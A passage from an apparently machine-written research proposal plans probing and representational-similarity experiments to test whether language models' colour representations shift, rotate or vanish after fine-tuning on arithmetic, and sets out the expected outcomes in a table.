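| Ordinary text alone | shows how much the colours drift without arithmetic |

The English colour descriptions from the multilingual study would supply the colours, placed in a fixed sentence. To prevent a probe from memorising words, the researcher would leave out all the descriptions that share a colour word, such as every kind of green, and test on those. At each checkpoint and layer, she would then compare four probes for CIELAB coordinates, and repeat the comparison for RGB:

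- the old probe, exactly as fitted before training
- the old probe with only its constant shift refitted
- the old probe after a linear translation of the new activations into the old ones
- a new probe, fitted to the new activations.

The translation comes from Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, a study of image networks that learn several tasks in turn. They fitted a linear map from a network's later activations back to its earlier ones and then applied the old probes. This restored most of the lost accuracy, but recovery was complete for only one of the four training methods they compared. For colour, the researcher should fit the map on a large sample of text without colour words. A map fitted on the colours themselves could repair changes specific to colour, so its success would not show that the colours had moved with everything else.

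RSA between the old and new colour vectors, using straight-line distances, would show whether the arrangement itself had changed. If the changes are large enough to matter, the possible outcomes are:

| What training did to the colours | Old probe | With new shift | After translation | New probe | RSA, old with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moved them all by the same amount | fails | works | works | works | near 1 |
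| rotated them together with other words | fails | fails | works | works | near 1 |
| stretched them together with other words | fails | fails | works | works | lower |
| moved them separately from other words, but kept the information | fails | fails | fails | works | varies |
| removed the information | fails | fails | fails | fails | varies |

A rotation towards directions the probe ignores could leave the old probe working, as one did for harmful requests. In the last row, RSA could stay high if most of the distance between colour words had never depended on colour.

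The researcher must compare a new probe's score with the score before arithmetic training, choosing the penalty again by the same procedure and allowing for the drift in the text-only copy. Shuffled colours would again show what a probe scores by chance. A probe for something unrelated, such as city positions, would show whether any damage was specific to colour. If the new colour probe failed, she could briefly train the model on text containing colour words. A fast recovery, like that of French in the bilingual model, would suggest that the information had survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

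The gradient argument implies that training Llama on bare equations should leave the colour embeddings at layer 0 unchanged, apart from a slight uniform shrinkage. Any other result would point to a mistake in the code. In Gemma, the colour embeddings should mostly shift together. For the middle layers, existing evidence favours a shift or rotation early in training, with real loss only after much longer training.

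Repeating the experiment at half the learning rate would help to explain any loss of colour information. The loss should take about twice as many steps to appear if training on equations systematically removes that information, and about four times as many if it comes from accumulated noise.

Researchers could make a first attempt without training anything, by using the models that Huan and colleagues put online to compare the colour geometry of Qwen3-14B-Base with that of its supervised and reinforcement-trained versions. The comparison could not show when a change happened, and any colour words in the mathematics problems would make it a less pure test than training on bare equations would be.
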